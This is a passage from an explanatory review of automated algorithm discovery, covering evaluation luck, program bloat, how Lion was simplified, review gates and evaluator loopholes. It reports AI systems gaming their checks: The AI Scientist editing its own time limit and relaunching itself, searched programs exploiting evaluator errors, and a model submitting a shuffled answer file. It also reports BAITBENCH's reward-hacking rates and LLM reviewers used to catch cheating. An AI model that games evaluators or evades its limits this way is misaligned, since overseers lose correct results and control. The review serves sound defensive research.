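Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, found this kind of luck in searches for scaffolds. A scaffold is a program that makes a series of calls to a language model, for example to solve a problem, check the answer and revise it. Each search tested each of its scaffolds three times on questions from a 2024 mathematics competition and chose the one with the best score. The researchers then tested the chosen scaffolds on the 2025 competition.

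All of the chosen scaffolds did worse on the 2025 questions than a simple majority vote, which asks the model the same question five or ten times and takes the most common answer. The scaffolds' accuracy fell by more than 10% from the 2024 competition to the 2025 one, while the majority vote's fell by about 5%. The 2025 questions were probably harder, but that doesn't explain the extra drop. When the researchers tested the scaffolds ten times on the 2024 questions, their accuracy was lower than the searches had reported, so the searches had selected them partly by luck.

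Gideoni and colleagues recommend a staged test here too. They estimate that retesting only the top 20% of scaffolds more thoroughly takes half the resources of testing all of them thoroughly. With this method and a more robust way of comparing scores, even independent sampling found a better scaffold. That scaffold did about as well as a ten-answer majority vote, which needs no search.

METR (2026) found the same problem in searches with larger budgets. It ran six AI agents on a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The best recorded scores of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 improved during the search, but the gains disappeared when METR retested their final programs. The newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements.

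Retesting doesn't help when the evaluator has an error, because the program gets the same wrong score each time. If one candidate in 1,000 exploits such an error, a search of 100 candidates has about a 10% chance of including one. A search of 10,000 will almost certainly include one, and the false score may make that candidate the winner.

Oved and colleagues found an example in the task of copying data between cloud regions. The evaluator calculated the cost from network data that each program submitted with its plan, instead of from the original network. One winning program delivered all the data, so it passed the check for missing data, but the evaluator calculated only a fraction of its true cost. Running the program again gave the same score. The researchers found the problem only by comparing the submitted network with the original.

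A smaller search budget lowers the chance of finding such an error but may not prevent it. In the transaction-scheduling task, the search needed little time or compute to find the program that scheduled only three transactions.

### Keeping the limit out of reach

The AI Scientist is a 2024 system in which language models propose ideas, run experiments and write papers. Its developers set a time limit for each experiment. *The AI Scientist* (2024) reports that when some experiments exceeded the limit, the system tried to extend it by editing the code instead of making the experiment faster. The developers later told Dharna and colleagues that in one case it changed the limit from two hours to four. The system could edit the code that set the limit, and changing a number was easier than speeding up an experiment.

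In another run, the system wrote code that relaunched itself, and the number of processes grew until a person stepped in. In a third, it saved a copy of its model after every training update and used nearly a terabyte of storage. A time limit alone controls neither problem well. A program that starts 100 copies of itself can use up to 100 times the processor time within the same two hours, if the machine has enough processors. Developers therefore need separate limits on processes, memory and storage.

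The developers acknowledged that their system had minimal sandboxing. They recommended running it in a container, with restricted internet access and a limit on storage.

*CodeScientist* (2025) describes a system whose container stops any experiment after a set time (7,200 seconds in one example) and returns any files saved so far. An agent that can't extend the limit may change the experiment instead, so the agent is instructed to save time by using less data, such as half the training set, and not to change the algorithm.

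In *Infinity Machine* (2026), a core program outside the research agent's control limits the agent's spending. Once a run's cost reaches its cap, the core program stops the agent at its next call to a language model, so the run can go slightly over the cap. A second budget covers the whole session and prevents new agents from starting.

### What a search costs today

The Lion search used about 3,000 days of chip time, but many searches are now cheap enough for one person to pay for. Cheng and colleagues list ten searches from 2025 that each ran for 100 iterations, took one to eight hours and cost no more than $30. Georgiev and colleagues beat the best published result on one fairly simple mathematical problem with a few dollars' worth of calls to a cheap language model.

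At these prices, cost hardly limits who can run a small search or how often. A cap on each search also does little to limit the total number of programs tested if the developer can start another search. Thirty searches of 100 programs test 3,000 programs in total, and the best score among them can owe as much to luck as the best score from a single search of 3,000.

A cap on the number of programs is also an imprecise limit on computation. Oved and colleagues found that proposing one program took between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, depending on the task and the search method. On one task, a method used 1.9 times as many tokens as another to propose the same number of programs, so they compared methods at equal token counts. A token limit accounts for these differences but not for the computation used to run the programs.

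The effect of a cap also depends on how quickly a method finds good programs. In one task from Chen, Ge and colleagues, four methods each reduced a model's training time to 270 seconds. They first reached this result after 12, 39, 50 and 99 experiments. A cap of 20 experiments would have stopped three of them before they reached it.

Budgets still matter when each test is expensive. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that one earlier search spent $300 evaluating about 50 scaffolds. METR spent more than $10,000 on its training contest, and experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, although METR thinks its setup was inefficient. METR also says that testing whether a new training method works on the largest models can take millions of dollars of computation. Someone with $30 may be able to discover a promising method, but only an organisation with that much computing power can test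 it at full scale.

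## Can a discovered program be simplified until people understand it?

The program that became the optimizer Lion had 21 lines when it came out of the search, and eight of them did nothing. Researchers reduced it to six lines that can be written as a short formula. Some of their changes can't affect what the program does, but others can, and only tests support those.

### Why evolved programs grow

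Researchers in genetic programming use the word "bloat" for the build-up of useless code. *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming* (2018) quotes a common definition: "program growth without (significant) return in terms of fitness", where fitness means the program's score. Bloated programs can take longer to run and are harder to read.

Discovered programs are often long partly because long programs outnumber short ones. Every behaviour has a shortest program but no longest one, because any program can be extended with another useless line. *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024) explains that a search guided only by scores will therefore find more long versions of a good program than short ones.

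Useless code may also protect the useful code around it. Suppose a program has 10 useful lines and each mutation changes one line at random. Every mutation changes a useful line and will probably do damage. If the program also has 30 unused lines, three out of four mutations change an unused line instead, and the copy scores as well as its parent. *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (2017) traces this theory to Andrew Singleton, who applied it to searches that swap parts between programs.

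Unused lines can also become useful later. The search for Lion inserted, deleted or changed one statement at a time. An improvement might need three new lines: one to square the gradient, one to average the squares, and one to divide by the result. The first two have no effect until the third is added, so Chen and colleagues let candidate programs keep redundant statements during the search.

According to *Avoiding the Bloat with Stochastic Grammar-based Genetic Programming*, removing unused code in every generation made genetic programming perform significantly worse. The loss of either protection or building material could explain that result.

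### Charging for length

Developers can discourage long programs by subtracting a penalty:

adjusted score = score − c × length

Suppose program A has 20 lines and an accuracy of 80%, while program B has 60 lines and an accuracy of 81%. If the penalty c is 0.05 percentage points per line, A scores 79 and B scores 78. If c is 0.01, B scores higher, at 80.4 to 79.8. The two tie when c is 0.025. By choosing c, the developer decides how much accuracy the 40 extra lines must add.

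Unlike a fixed maximum length, a length penalty leaves long programs in the search space. But the penalty can still stop the search from assembling the three-line improvement above, because the first two lines lower the adjusted score before the third makes up for them. A milder rule uses length only to choose between programs with equal scores. A program can easily get around a line count by packing several operations into one line, so it is better to count operations.

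Cheng and colleagues recommend a penalty on lines of code for another reason. A program that stores answers to particular test cases needs a line or table entry for each one, so the penalty favours a general method.

The Lion search kept unused lines in its stored programs, where later mutations could use them, but skipped those lines when it ran a candidate.

### What the search for Lion could express

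Each candidate was a single function that the training loop called at every step. It took the network's weights, the gradient, the current learning rate and two stored variables, and returned the change to the weights and new values for the stored variables. AdamW, the standard optimizer the search started from, also stores two values per weight, so no candidate could need more stored memory than AdamW.

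A candidate program could have any number of lines, each applying one of 45 mathematical functions. In early experiments, the team also allowed conditions, loops and new functions, but dropped them because they brought no improvement. Leaving them out makes simplification easier, because a program without branches runs the same lines in the same order every time, and software can trace exactly which lines affect the result.

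Before running a candidate program, the system traced it, a step Chen and colleagues call abstract execution. It checked that types and shapes matched. It also recognised candidates that computed the same thing as an earlier program and reused the earlier score, which cut the compute needed for the search about tenfold. The system recorded which lines each variable's value depended on, and a line was redundant if no returned value depended on it. Towards the end of five searches, about 70% of statements were redundant, so removing them cut programs to about a third of their original length.

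### From 21 lines to six

Lion's raw program is below, with constants rounded and some variables renamed. The weights are w, the gradient is g, the learning rate is lr, and the stored variables are m and v. The function interp(x, y, a) computes (1 − a)x + ay.

```
g = clip(g, lr)          # limit the gradient's overall length
m = clip(m, lr)          # unused
a = sqrt(0.627)          # unused
b = sign(v)              # unused
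b = v - v                # unused
g = arcsin(g)            # change each value slightly
m = interp(g, v, 0.900)  # mix the gradient with its history
s = m * m                # square the mixture
v = interp(g, m, 1.109)  # update the history
a = tanh(a)              # unused
lr = lr * 0.000217       # set the step size
update = m * lr          # scale the mixture
s = sqrt(s)              # undo the square, losing the sign
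update = update / s      # divide by the mixture's size
d = lr * 0.460           # set the strength of weight decay
s = square(s)            # unused
d = d * w                # pull each weight towards zero
m = cosh(update)         # store a value for the next step
lr = tan(1.457)          # unused
update = update + d      # combine the two changes
lr = cos(a)              # unused
return update, m, v
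```

Deleting the eight unused lines is safe for every input, because the 45 functions only return values. In Python, a line whose result is never used can still write a file or change a global variable, so deleting it could change what the program does.

The line with cosh is useless too, but the software kept it because the function returns m. The next training step overwrites m before the stored value can affect anything, which a reviewer can see only by following two steps in a row. Without that line, the optimizer needs to store only v, one value per weight instead of AdamW's two. Training one image model took at least 16 of Google's TPU chips with AdamW and 8 with Lion.

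Three other lines square m, take the square root and divide m by the result. Since √(m²) is the size of m without its sign, m/√(m²) is 1 when m is positive and −1 when it is negative, the same as sign(m). The sign function is safer where the two differ. At zero, the original divides by zero and the sign function returns zero. They can also differ for tiny values, because 32-bit arithmetic rounds the square of 10^−25 to zero.

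The two interp lines merge by substitution:

m = 0.1g + 0.9v

new v = −0.109g + 1.109m = 0.002g + 0.998v

The history is therefore a single running average of the gradients. The raw constants multiply to 0.998, but Chen and colleagues give the merged constant as about 0.99, which is Lion's default. The merge is exact, but replacing 0.998 with 0.99 shortens the average from roughly the last 560 steps to roughly the last 100.

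Chen and colleagues removed clip and arcsin because they saw no loss of quality without them. Removing arcsin probably matters little, since arcsin(x) is almost equal to x when x is small. Removing clip can reverse an update. In a network with one weight, a history of 0.5 and a sudden gradient of −50, the mixture without clip is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 50 = −4.55. If clip first limits the gradient to −1, the mixture is 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35, so the weight moves the other way. The raw program also uses the learning rate as the limit, so if the learning rate falls during training, as it usually does, late gradients count for less in the history.

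Finally, the researchers turned the remaining constants into settings that users can tune and renamed the history m. The result is Lion:

c = β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

w ← w − η(sign(c) + λw)

m ← β₂m + (1 − β₂)g

Here η is the learning rate, λ is the strength of weight decay, and the defaults are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99.

| Step | Justification | What a reviewer may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the eight unused lines and cosh | No change to the weights depends on them | The updates are the same on every input |
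| Replace m/√(m²) with sign(m) | Algebra | The updates are the same unless m is zero or tiny |
| Merge the two averages | Algebra | The updates are the same apart from rounding errors |
| Change 0.998 to 0.99 | Tests of the finished optimizer | The new value works on the tested tasks |
| Remove clip and arcsin | Tests found no loss | The shorter program did as well on the tested tasks but may differ elsewhere |

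Earlier test results still apply to the shorter program after the exact steps. The other steps produce a new program, which the developer has to test again, as Chen and colleagues did with Lion.

Tests also show when a simplification goes too far. When the team replaced Lion's two constants with a single one, accuracy on an image task fell from 79.5% to 78.2%, below AdamW's 78.9%. *LionMuon* (2026) found the same pattern in language-model training with a method that combines Lion with another optimizer. Every unequal pair of constants beat every equal pair, and the pair 0.9 and 0.99 did best.

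The formula shows what Lion does but not why it works. The researchers suggest that taking the sign adds noise, which helps the trained network handle new data. Consistent with this, Lion had a higher training error than AdamW on one image task but better accuracy on new images, though that doesn't show that noise was the cause.

### Where Lion stands now

Lion remains competitive with AdamW in language-model training, but newer optimizers outperform both. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), Wen, Hall and colleagues tuned each optimizer separately on language models with up to about 520 million parameters. Lion was at most 5% slower than AdamW and sometimes faster, but it did worse relative to AdamW as the models grew.

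The fastest optimizers in those tests, such as Muon and SOAP, treat a layer's weights as a matrix and use matrix multiplication to compute the update. Khona, Vavre and colleagues found in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) that both also beat AdamW on models with several billion parameters. The developers of GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and other leading open models have adopted Muon, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Lion's search could not have found Muon, because its search space had no function that multiplies matrices. Chen and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that the space lacked the functions needed for more advanced optimizers of this kind.

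Lion's short formula has still been useful because it shows that, apart from weight decay, every weight moves by the full learning rate at each step, however small its gradient. A reader can therefore predict that Lion needs a lower learning rate than AdamW. *PowerStep* (2026) confirmed this on two language models, where Lion came close to AdamW at the lower rate that Lion's developers recommend but became unstable at AdamW's rate.

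Researchers can also reuse parts of a rule they understand. The method in *LionMuon* takes a Muon step at regular intervals and, in between, Lion steps, which need less computation. With one Muon step in five, its best tuning run reached a loss of 2.825, against 2.838 for Muon alone.

### Lines that work by coincidence

A program can consist entirely of useful lines and still mislead a reader. *AutoML-Zero* describes a vector length that happened to be a good learning rate, an example of what it calls hyperparameter coupling. Exact simplification keeps such an expression because the program depends on it.

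The search tasks in that case had 16 input features, and the final task had 3,072. If a vector's entries stay about the same size, its length grows with the square root of the number of entries, so going from 16 to 3,072 makes it about 14 times as long and raises the learning rate by the same factor. A test with 16 features can't reveal the problem, but one with 32 or 64 might. The developers restored the performance with a tunable constant, but the result was a different program.

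Other lines look meaningless until someone follows them over many steps. One evolved program had the line `s3 = arctan(s3)`, where s3 was the learning rate. Each step lowered the rate slightly, from 0.37 to 0.354, then to 0.341, and so on. Gradually lowering the learning rate is a standard technique for training quickly. All 30 searches with little training time found some way to do this, compared with 3 of 30 searches with more time. This is good evidence that the technique helps and that the line isn't an accident of one search.

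In searches with ten image classes instead of two, 24 of 30 programs based the learning rate on the average of the network's weights, but none did in the 30 comparison runs. The developers could read this line of code and knew it wasn't there by chance, but they didn't know why it helped.

To find out which parts of their best program mattered, the developers removed six sections one at a time, retuning the constants after each removal. Four removals noticeably reduced accuracy, and the developers dropped the other two sections to make the code easier to read. The four useful sections also helped when the developers added them to simpler programs. This second test is valuable because a section might have helped the original program only by correcting a fault elsewhere in it.

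### Longer code from language models

Language models write long programs partly for reasons other than bloat. In Cheng and colleagues' ten tasks, programs averaged 262 lines with the OpenEvolve framework, 406 with GEPA and 458 with ShinkaEvolve. Length varied about as much with the choice of model, averaging 461 lines for GPT-5 and 289 for Gemini 3. GPT-5 tended to divide its code into many small functions and to handle many unusual cases.

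Longer programs were not consistently better or worse. GPT-5's longer programs did better with GEPA on tasks that combined several techniques, while Gemini 3's shorter programs did better on some simpler tasks. On a network traffic control task with ShinkaEvolve, GPT-5's code had memory bugs, such as using data after deleting it, that Gemini 3's shorter code did not have. This comparison covers one task and two different models, so length may not have caused the bugs. Cheng and colleagues nevertheless recommend filtering out very long programs.

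They report they readily understood the solutions in all ten tasks. Code from a language model usually has meaningful names and a familiar structure, so 400 lines of it are easier to follow than 400 lines produced by random mutations. But it is harder to shorten safely. If a program has ten lines that handle a server failure and no server fails in the tests, removing those lines doesn't lower the score. A developer who simplified the program as the AutoML-Zero team did would delete them. The tests therefore have to include rare cases before anyone uses them to decide what to remove.

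### A rule with no lines to read

All these methods need a program with separate steps. *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) describes DiscoRL, a Google DeepMind system that produces a learning rule in the form of a neural network. An agent chooses actions and also makes predictions with no predefined meaning. The rule network takes these outputs and the rewards that follow as input, and produces targets for the agent to match. Training adjusts the rule network's weights so that agents using it earn more reward.

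The rule that DiscoRL learned from Atari games beat existing rules on those games and outperformed several leading methods on tasks not used during discovery. A learned rule can therefore transfer well even if nobody can read it. Chen and colleagues had argued in 2023 that neural-network optimizers generalize poorly beyond the small tasks used to train them, while symbolic programs are easier to understand and transfer.

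A reviewer can see what each term does in a readable rule such as DQNReg. DiscoRL's rule has no such terms because it is a neural network, and its behaviour depends on many weights together. A developer could train a smaller network to imitate it, but that would also be a network, and the developer could only find out how closely the two agree by testing them.

Researchers did learn something by studying the rule from outside. For example, the agent's predictions carry information about coming events such as large rewards. Developers also still choose what the rule network receives and returns, so the network can set targets for an agent but can't open a file. But they can't work out from its weights which targets it will set in an untested situation.

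## What can reviewers catch before a discovered algorithm is used?

Even when discovered programs are readable, a search can produce too many to review. If a search evaluates 20,000 programs and a reviewer spends ten minutes on each, the review takes 3,333 hours, or about 83 working weeks, and ten minutes is very little for a program of a thousand lines. People therefore read only the programs with the best scores. Reviewing the top 20 at the same rate takes less than four hours.

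A search that picks finalists by score also selects for any flaw that the score rewards. Suppose 20 of 20,000 programs exploit an error in the evaluator and outscore all the others. A reviewer who read 20 programs at random would have about a 2% chance of seeing the exploit, but the 20 finalists all contain it. A reviewer who recognises it will know that the evaluator is wrong but have no valid finalist to approve, and one who misses it will approve a program that exploits the error, whichever finalist they choose.

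Developers can place a review gate, where a person or a separate checker must approve something before it goes further, at three points:

| Gate | What reviewers examine | How much there is |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | The problem statement, starting program and evaluator | One set for the whole search |
| During the run | Scores, outputs and suspicious programs | Thousands of programs, so software does most of the work |
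| Before adoption | The finalists | A few programs |

Mistakes are cheapest to fix before the run, because one correction to the evaluator applies to every candidate.

### Finding the right goal

Bäuerle and colleagues studied how 11 mathematicians from universities in the US and Europe used AlphaEvolve over three months. Some of them rarely wrote code. Each had a 45-minute introduction, then worked on problems they chose and could reach AlphaEvolve's developers in a shared chat. The researchers interviewed the participants after three or four weeks, analysed the chat, and logged more than 2,300 experiments.

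That is over 200 experiments per person, partly because the participants often had to revise what they were asking for. Bäuerle and colleagues use the term "intentmaking" for this process, in which people discover and refine their own goal by running an experiment, looking at the results and changing the specification. The study doesn't report how long this took on average. One typical participant ran many short experiments on a problem before starting runs that lasted several days. Google's in-house experts, who had used AlphaEvolve earlier, spent many months learning how to state problems so that it found valid solutions.

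In one case, a mathematician wanted as few flat cuts as possible that together slice every edge of a shape. Scoring only complete solutions didn't show whether the search was getting closer. The obvious remedy was partial credit for slicing most of the edges, but the mathematician warned, as only someone who knew the problem could, that a 99% solution looks very different from a complete one. A member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested a high penalty for each missed edge, so that the search could pass through incomplete solutions but complete ones would still score higher.

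A language-model assistant drafted the evaluator, the problem statement and the starting program from a short description, so the participants didn't have to write the evaluator themselves. The drafts were sometimes wrong, and one participant found that asking the assistant to update one function sometimes destroyed the rest of the evaluation code. A person therefore has to recheck the evaluator after every change, even a small one.

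Before launching a search, participants could run the starting program once and see its scores and a picture of its output. A second language model, the critique agent, compared the set-up with a list of exploits that the AlphaEvolve team had seen. Bäuerle and colleagues say the agent was effective at spotting common exploits, but they give no detection rate and acknowledge that the evidence for such tools is limited.

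Cheating remained common once the searches were running. One program returned a custom list type that redefined "length", so an evaluator relying on that definition would have received whatever number the program specified. Copying the result into an ordinary list before measuring it would prevent this. Developers can look for such gaps before the run by testing the evaluator on a few programs written to cheat and checking that they all fail.

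During a run, participants rarely read the programs. They looked at the score chart, pictures, and the mathematical objects the programs produced. These checks can reveal that an object is invalid or that recent gains are no larger than rounding errors. They work less well when the program itself is the product, because a picture of one output doesn't show what the program will do with other inputs.

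### Evaluators that only approximate the goal

An expert can state the right goal and still have an evaluator that measures it only approximately. Georgiev and colleagues, who tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems, found that it exploited such approximations. A typical case is a condition that must hold everywhere but that the evaluator tests only at certain points. Suppose a function must never be negative, and the evaluator checks it at 0, 1, 2 and so on. The function

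f(x) = −sin²(πx)

passes, because it is zero at every whole number, but it is negative everywhere in between. Checking at every tenth of a unit would catch this function, but not −sin²(10πx).

The first problem that Georgiev and colleagues tried involved integrals, which measure the area under a curve. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated the integrals numerically. The search always ended with a highly irregular function for which the estimates were wrong, giving it an impossibly high score.

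They would now allow only step functions, which are flat on each of a fixed number of equal intervals, and would limit their height. The area under a step function is the sum of the heights times the width of an interval, so it doesn't need to be estimated. The restriction excludes most functions, but under it AlphaEvolve improved the best known results on several related problems.

Rounding can also create a loophole. Computers usually store numbers to about 16 digits, and a search can find cases where the rounding errors add up to a better score. Exact fractions avoid this but make the evaluator slower. Georgiev and colleagues tried both kinds of evaluator on one problem. Developers can use the fast one during the search and the exact one on the final candidates.

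An approximate score is enough if a proof covers the remaining error. One problem is to find how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593, one more than the previous record. Because of rounding, the evaluator could confirm only that the total overlap was below about 10^−20. Mathematicians then used a simple argument to show that an arrangement this close to valid can be turned into an exactly valid one.

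### Language models as reviewers

A language model can read every candidate program, which people can't. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* describes a framework called Vesper, in which an agent reads each program's code after scoring and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. The same agent decides which programs can become parents.

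Vesper's developers tested it on fitting 26 non-overlapping circles into a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The best human result was 2.634. When the stronger of two models wrote the programs and no agent reviewed them, some programs scored more than 10 billion.

No reviewer is needed to reject such a score. Circles that don't overlap have a total area of at most 1, the area of the square, so πΣr² ≤ 1. The square of a sum of 26 numbers is at most 26 times the sum of their squares, which gives:

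Σr ≤ √(26 Σr²) ≤ √(26/π) ≈ 2.88

Any higher score must be false. After the runs without a reviewer, the developers applied a similar rule and discarded all scores above 3. The best remaining score was 2.63599, the same as the best with the reviewing agent. The paper credits the agent with better results for the stronger model, but these scores don't show a benefit.

The reviewing agent used tokens, so the search produced 338 programs instead of 452 within the same budget. With the weaker model, the agent flagged nothing, and the best score was slightly lower than without the agent (2.62721 against 2.63586). Each set-up had only two runs on one task, so the differences in best score may be due to chance. A reviewing agent should be more useful when developers don't know an upper limit on the score, or when cheating raises the score only a little.

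*Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes a language model trained to write machine-learning programs. In early experiments, the model learned to shuffle the contents of the sample answer file, which shows the required format, and submit the result as a solution. The developers then had OpenAI's o3-mini judge each program before it ran. If o3-mini detects cheating, the program never runs, and the model being trained receives a reward of −0.5. Normal scores are converted to rewards between 0 and 1.

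Judging code before running it saves compute on rejected code, but the judge can't use the results. It may therefore miss a small change that an output check would easily catch, such as the five-character edit that removed CacheCraft's token limit. If the judge often mistakes a legitimate method for cheating during training, the model learns to avoid that method.

Neither project reports how often its reviewer was wrong. Vesper reports the shares of programs its agent flagged, but not how many of those programs were legitimate or how many cheats the agent missed. *Frontis-MA1* gives no rates at all. Someone would have to check a sample of both flagged and approved programs by hand to measure the error rates.

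A reviewer who catches most cheating programs can still miss the ones that score highest. Suppose 100 of 1,000 programs cheat, and the reviewer catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the honest ones. The reviewer then approves 855 honest programs and 10 cheating ones, so only about 1% of the approved programs cheat. But if cheating produces the highest scores, the 10 highest-scoring approved programs all cheat.

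Reviewers can catch more when they have evidence beyond the code. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and measures how often agents take them. Its two judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4, received the final program, a record of the files the agent had read and written, its calls to the evaluator, and recomputed scores. From this evidence, a judge can notice that an agent opened a file of answers even if the final program shows no sign of it. On average, the judges classified 57.1% of the runs by seven agents as reward hacking. Shortcuts were available in every task, so the rate in ordinary searches may be lower, but the result is a reason not to assume that most high scores were achieved without reward hacking.

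### Checks before use at Google

Google's data centres use a scheduler called Borg to assign computing jobs to machines. If a machine runs out of memory while its processor is still partly free, the rest of the processor goes to waste. AlphaEvolve searched for a rule that gives each machine a priority for a new job. Let c be the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m the share of its free memory. Novikov and colleagues give the rule as:

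priority = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

If the job would take half of a machine's processor capacity and half of its memory, the priority is −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3. If it would take 20% of the processor capacity and 80% of the memory on another machine, the priority is −(0.2 + 0.8 + 4 + 0.25) = −5.25. Borg favors the machine with the higher priority, so it avoids the second one, which would be left with plenty of processor capacity but little memory.

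During the search, the team used a simulator to test candidate rules on past records of jobs and machines. They then tested the winning rule on recent data that the search had not used, and it beat the existing rule. After Google introduced it in all its data centres, measurements showed that it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources, as the simulator had predicted. By May 2025 it had been in use for more than a year (Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind).

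The rule also couldn't do much harm, because Borg first identifies the machines that can run the job and the rule only ranks those. A bad rule could waste capacity, but it couldn't put a job on a machine without enough memory.

The team considered deep reinforcement learning, which would have trained a neural network to set the priorities. They chose the program because it performed better and because engineers can read it, predict what it will do and fix it. For example, engineers can see that the formula divides by c and by m, so it fails if a job asks for no processor capacity or no memory, and they can check whether such jobs occur. They would have to find this kind of weakness in a neural network by testing.

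AlphaEvolve also simplified an arithmetic circuit in one of Google's AI chips by removing unnecessary bits. Mistakes in a chip are much harder to correct than those in a scheduling rule, because nobody can edit the circuit after manufacture. The new version had to pass strict verification, and the chip's designers confirmed it was correct before Google included it in an upcoming chip. Novikov and colleagues don't say how much space or power it saved. Google's other design software later found the same simplification independently, which is further evidence that it was correct but also means AlphaEvolve's contribution here was small.

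Tests can settle whether an algorithm is correct only when there are few enough possible inputs to try them all. A circuit that multiplies two 8-bit numbers has 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, which a computer can test in full. With two 32-bit numbers there are about 18 billion billion pairs, so designers need a proof. Attention, a central calculation in language models, also has too many possible inputs to test them all. When AlphaEvolve changed it, software compared each new version with the original on random inputs during the search. Experts then confirmed that the final version, which was 32% faster, is correct for every input.

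Gorantala, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, used a similar division of work on code for fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it. The evaluator checked that each candidate gave correct results on test inputs and that any change to the encryption settings kept the required level of security. Only the best program went to a human programmer, who reviewed it before merging it into Google's library. After 24 hours of search, one of the main operations ran 2.5 times as fast.

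The largest single gain came when AlphaEvolve removed a step that converted numbers into another format, because the existing format, bf16, could already represent them. This is safe because the numbers lie between 0 and 255, and bf16 stores every whole number up to 256 exactly. But it rounds 257 to 256, so if a later change to the settings produced larger numbers, the program could give wrong answers without any error message. Tests with the current settings can't reveal this, but a reviewer who understands the change can write the assumption down or add a check for it.

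Gorantala and colleagues want software to prove that the new code always gives the same results as the old. They call this an unsolved research problem for their programs, so a person still has to approve each one.

### What a formal proof settles

For one mathematical result, Georgiev and colleagues did get a computer-checked proof. Take a grid of p × p × p points, where p is a prime number and a line that leaves the grid on one side comes back on the other. A Kakeya set is a set of these points that contains a complete line in every direction. The problem is to find a small one. The work went through four steps:

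1. AlphaEvolve found a program that builds small Kakeya sets for many different primes.
2. Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, worked out a formula for the size of the sets and wrote a proof in ordinary mathematical language.
3. The mathematicians compared the formula with the actual sizes for several primes.
4. AlphaProof, another Google system, translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

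The formula covers primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4:

size = p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

For p = 5, it gives 31.25 + 21.875 − 0.125 = 53 of the 125 points, which matches a count of the points one by one. This match makes a mistake less likely, but only a proof can cover all of the infinitely many primes.

In four dimensions, both the comparison and the Lean proof failed. Deep Think's formula ended in an error term, O(p^(3/2)), which means at most some constant times p^(3/2). The formula doesn't specify the constant, so no single count can contradict it. The proof also used elliptic curves, an advanced subject, and was too difficult for AlphaProof in 2025, so the mathematicians had to check it by hand, as they did in five dimensions. The three-dimensional proof was long but fairly elementary, and Lean's library already contained everything it needed.

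If Lean works correctly, a formal proof that it accepts shows that a statement follows from its definitions, so a reviewer doesn't have to check the reasoning or trust the system that produced it. But the reviewer still has to read the statement and the definitions. Suppose somebody mistakenly defined a Kakeya set as one that contains a line in *some* direction instead of every direction. A single line of p points would meet that definition, and Lean would accept a correct proof that it does, even though the proof would not be about Kakeya sets.

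Proofs about programs have the same limitation. The sorting program that returns an empty list provably returns a list in increasing order. To rule it out, the statement being proved must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Whoever writes the statement can leave a gap in it, just as the author of an evaluator can. But the statement is usually much shorter than the program, so people can review it more thoroughly.

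Some properties of a program depend on the world outside it. A developer could prove that Google's scheduling rule never divides by zero if every job needs some memory and processor capacity. But nobody could have proved that the rule would save 0.7% of the company's computing resources, because the savings depend on which jobs people submit.

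## How much discovery do restrictions cost?

A control that keeps bad programs out of a search can keep good ones out too. It can also help, because a search with fewer programs to choose from wastes less effort on poor ones. Suppose lower scores are better. Let F* be the best score that any program could achieve, F_S the best score in the search space S, and F_found the score that the search reaches. Then:

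F_found − F* = (F_found − F_S) + (F_S − F*)

The first bracket is what the search missed within S, and the second is what the restriction excluded. Removing programs from S often shrinks the first bracket but can never shrink the second.

Suppose the best possible score is 10, where lower is better, and a search in a wide space reaches 16. In a narrow space the best program scores 12, and the same search reaches 13. The narrow space gives the better result even though it excludes the best program. If a stronger search method later reaches 11 in the wide space, the narrow space becomes a handicap, because nothing in it scores below 12.

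### Two views of a hand-made space

*AutoML-Zero* argues against narrow search spaces. Searching a space built from human-designed parts favours algorithms like the ones people already have. Researchers also have to choose those parts carefully, which uses up the time that automation was supposed to save.

Supporters of open-ended search also argue from the history of science. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) point out that for many years AI researchers could not tell how useful deep neural networks would become. A search that kept only ideas with early promise might have dropped these networks.

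However, a search may succeed only because its space was well chosen. Good programs in AutoML-Zero's space were so rare that random search made no progress on the harder tasks. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* describes a trade-off between human bias and efficiency, because a space with many hand-picked decisions is easier to search but less likely to contain something truly new.

Safety is another reason to restrict a search. Ecoffet and colleagues compare two imaginary societies that want to develop a technology. Scientists in the first study whatever they like and share everything, while a central agency in the second decides what scientists study and limits what they share. The first will probably progress faster, but it may also spread knowledge of new weapons. The developer of an open-ended search faces a similar choice and has only indirect influence, like a regulator who sets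 the rules of an economy without choosing its products. Ecoffet and colleagues say they can offer few confident recommendations.

A restriction can block cheating without excluding any legitimate policy, as CacheCraft's developers showed when they made the evaluator count the tokens that each policy kept. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* that open-ended systems can't maximize speed, novelty and safety together, and that improving any two necessarily worsens the third. That is too strong as a general rule, because it can hold only for a system that has no waste left to remove.

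Sheth and colleagues don't want broad limits on creativity, and would allow more freedom in art or games than in medicine or robotics. They also propose keeping exploration within a small distance of behaviour known to be safe. For programs, someone would first have to define that distance. Counting changed characters wouldn't work, since CacheCraft's cheating policy differed from an honest one by only five characters.

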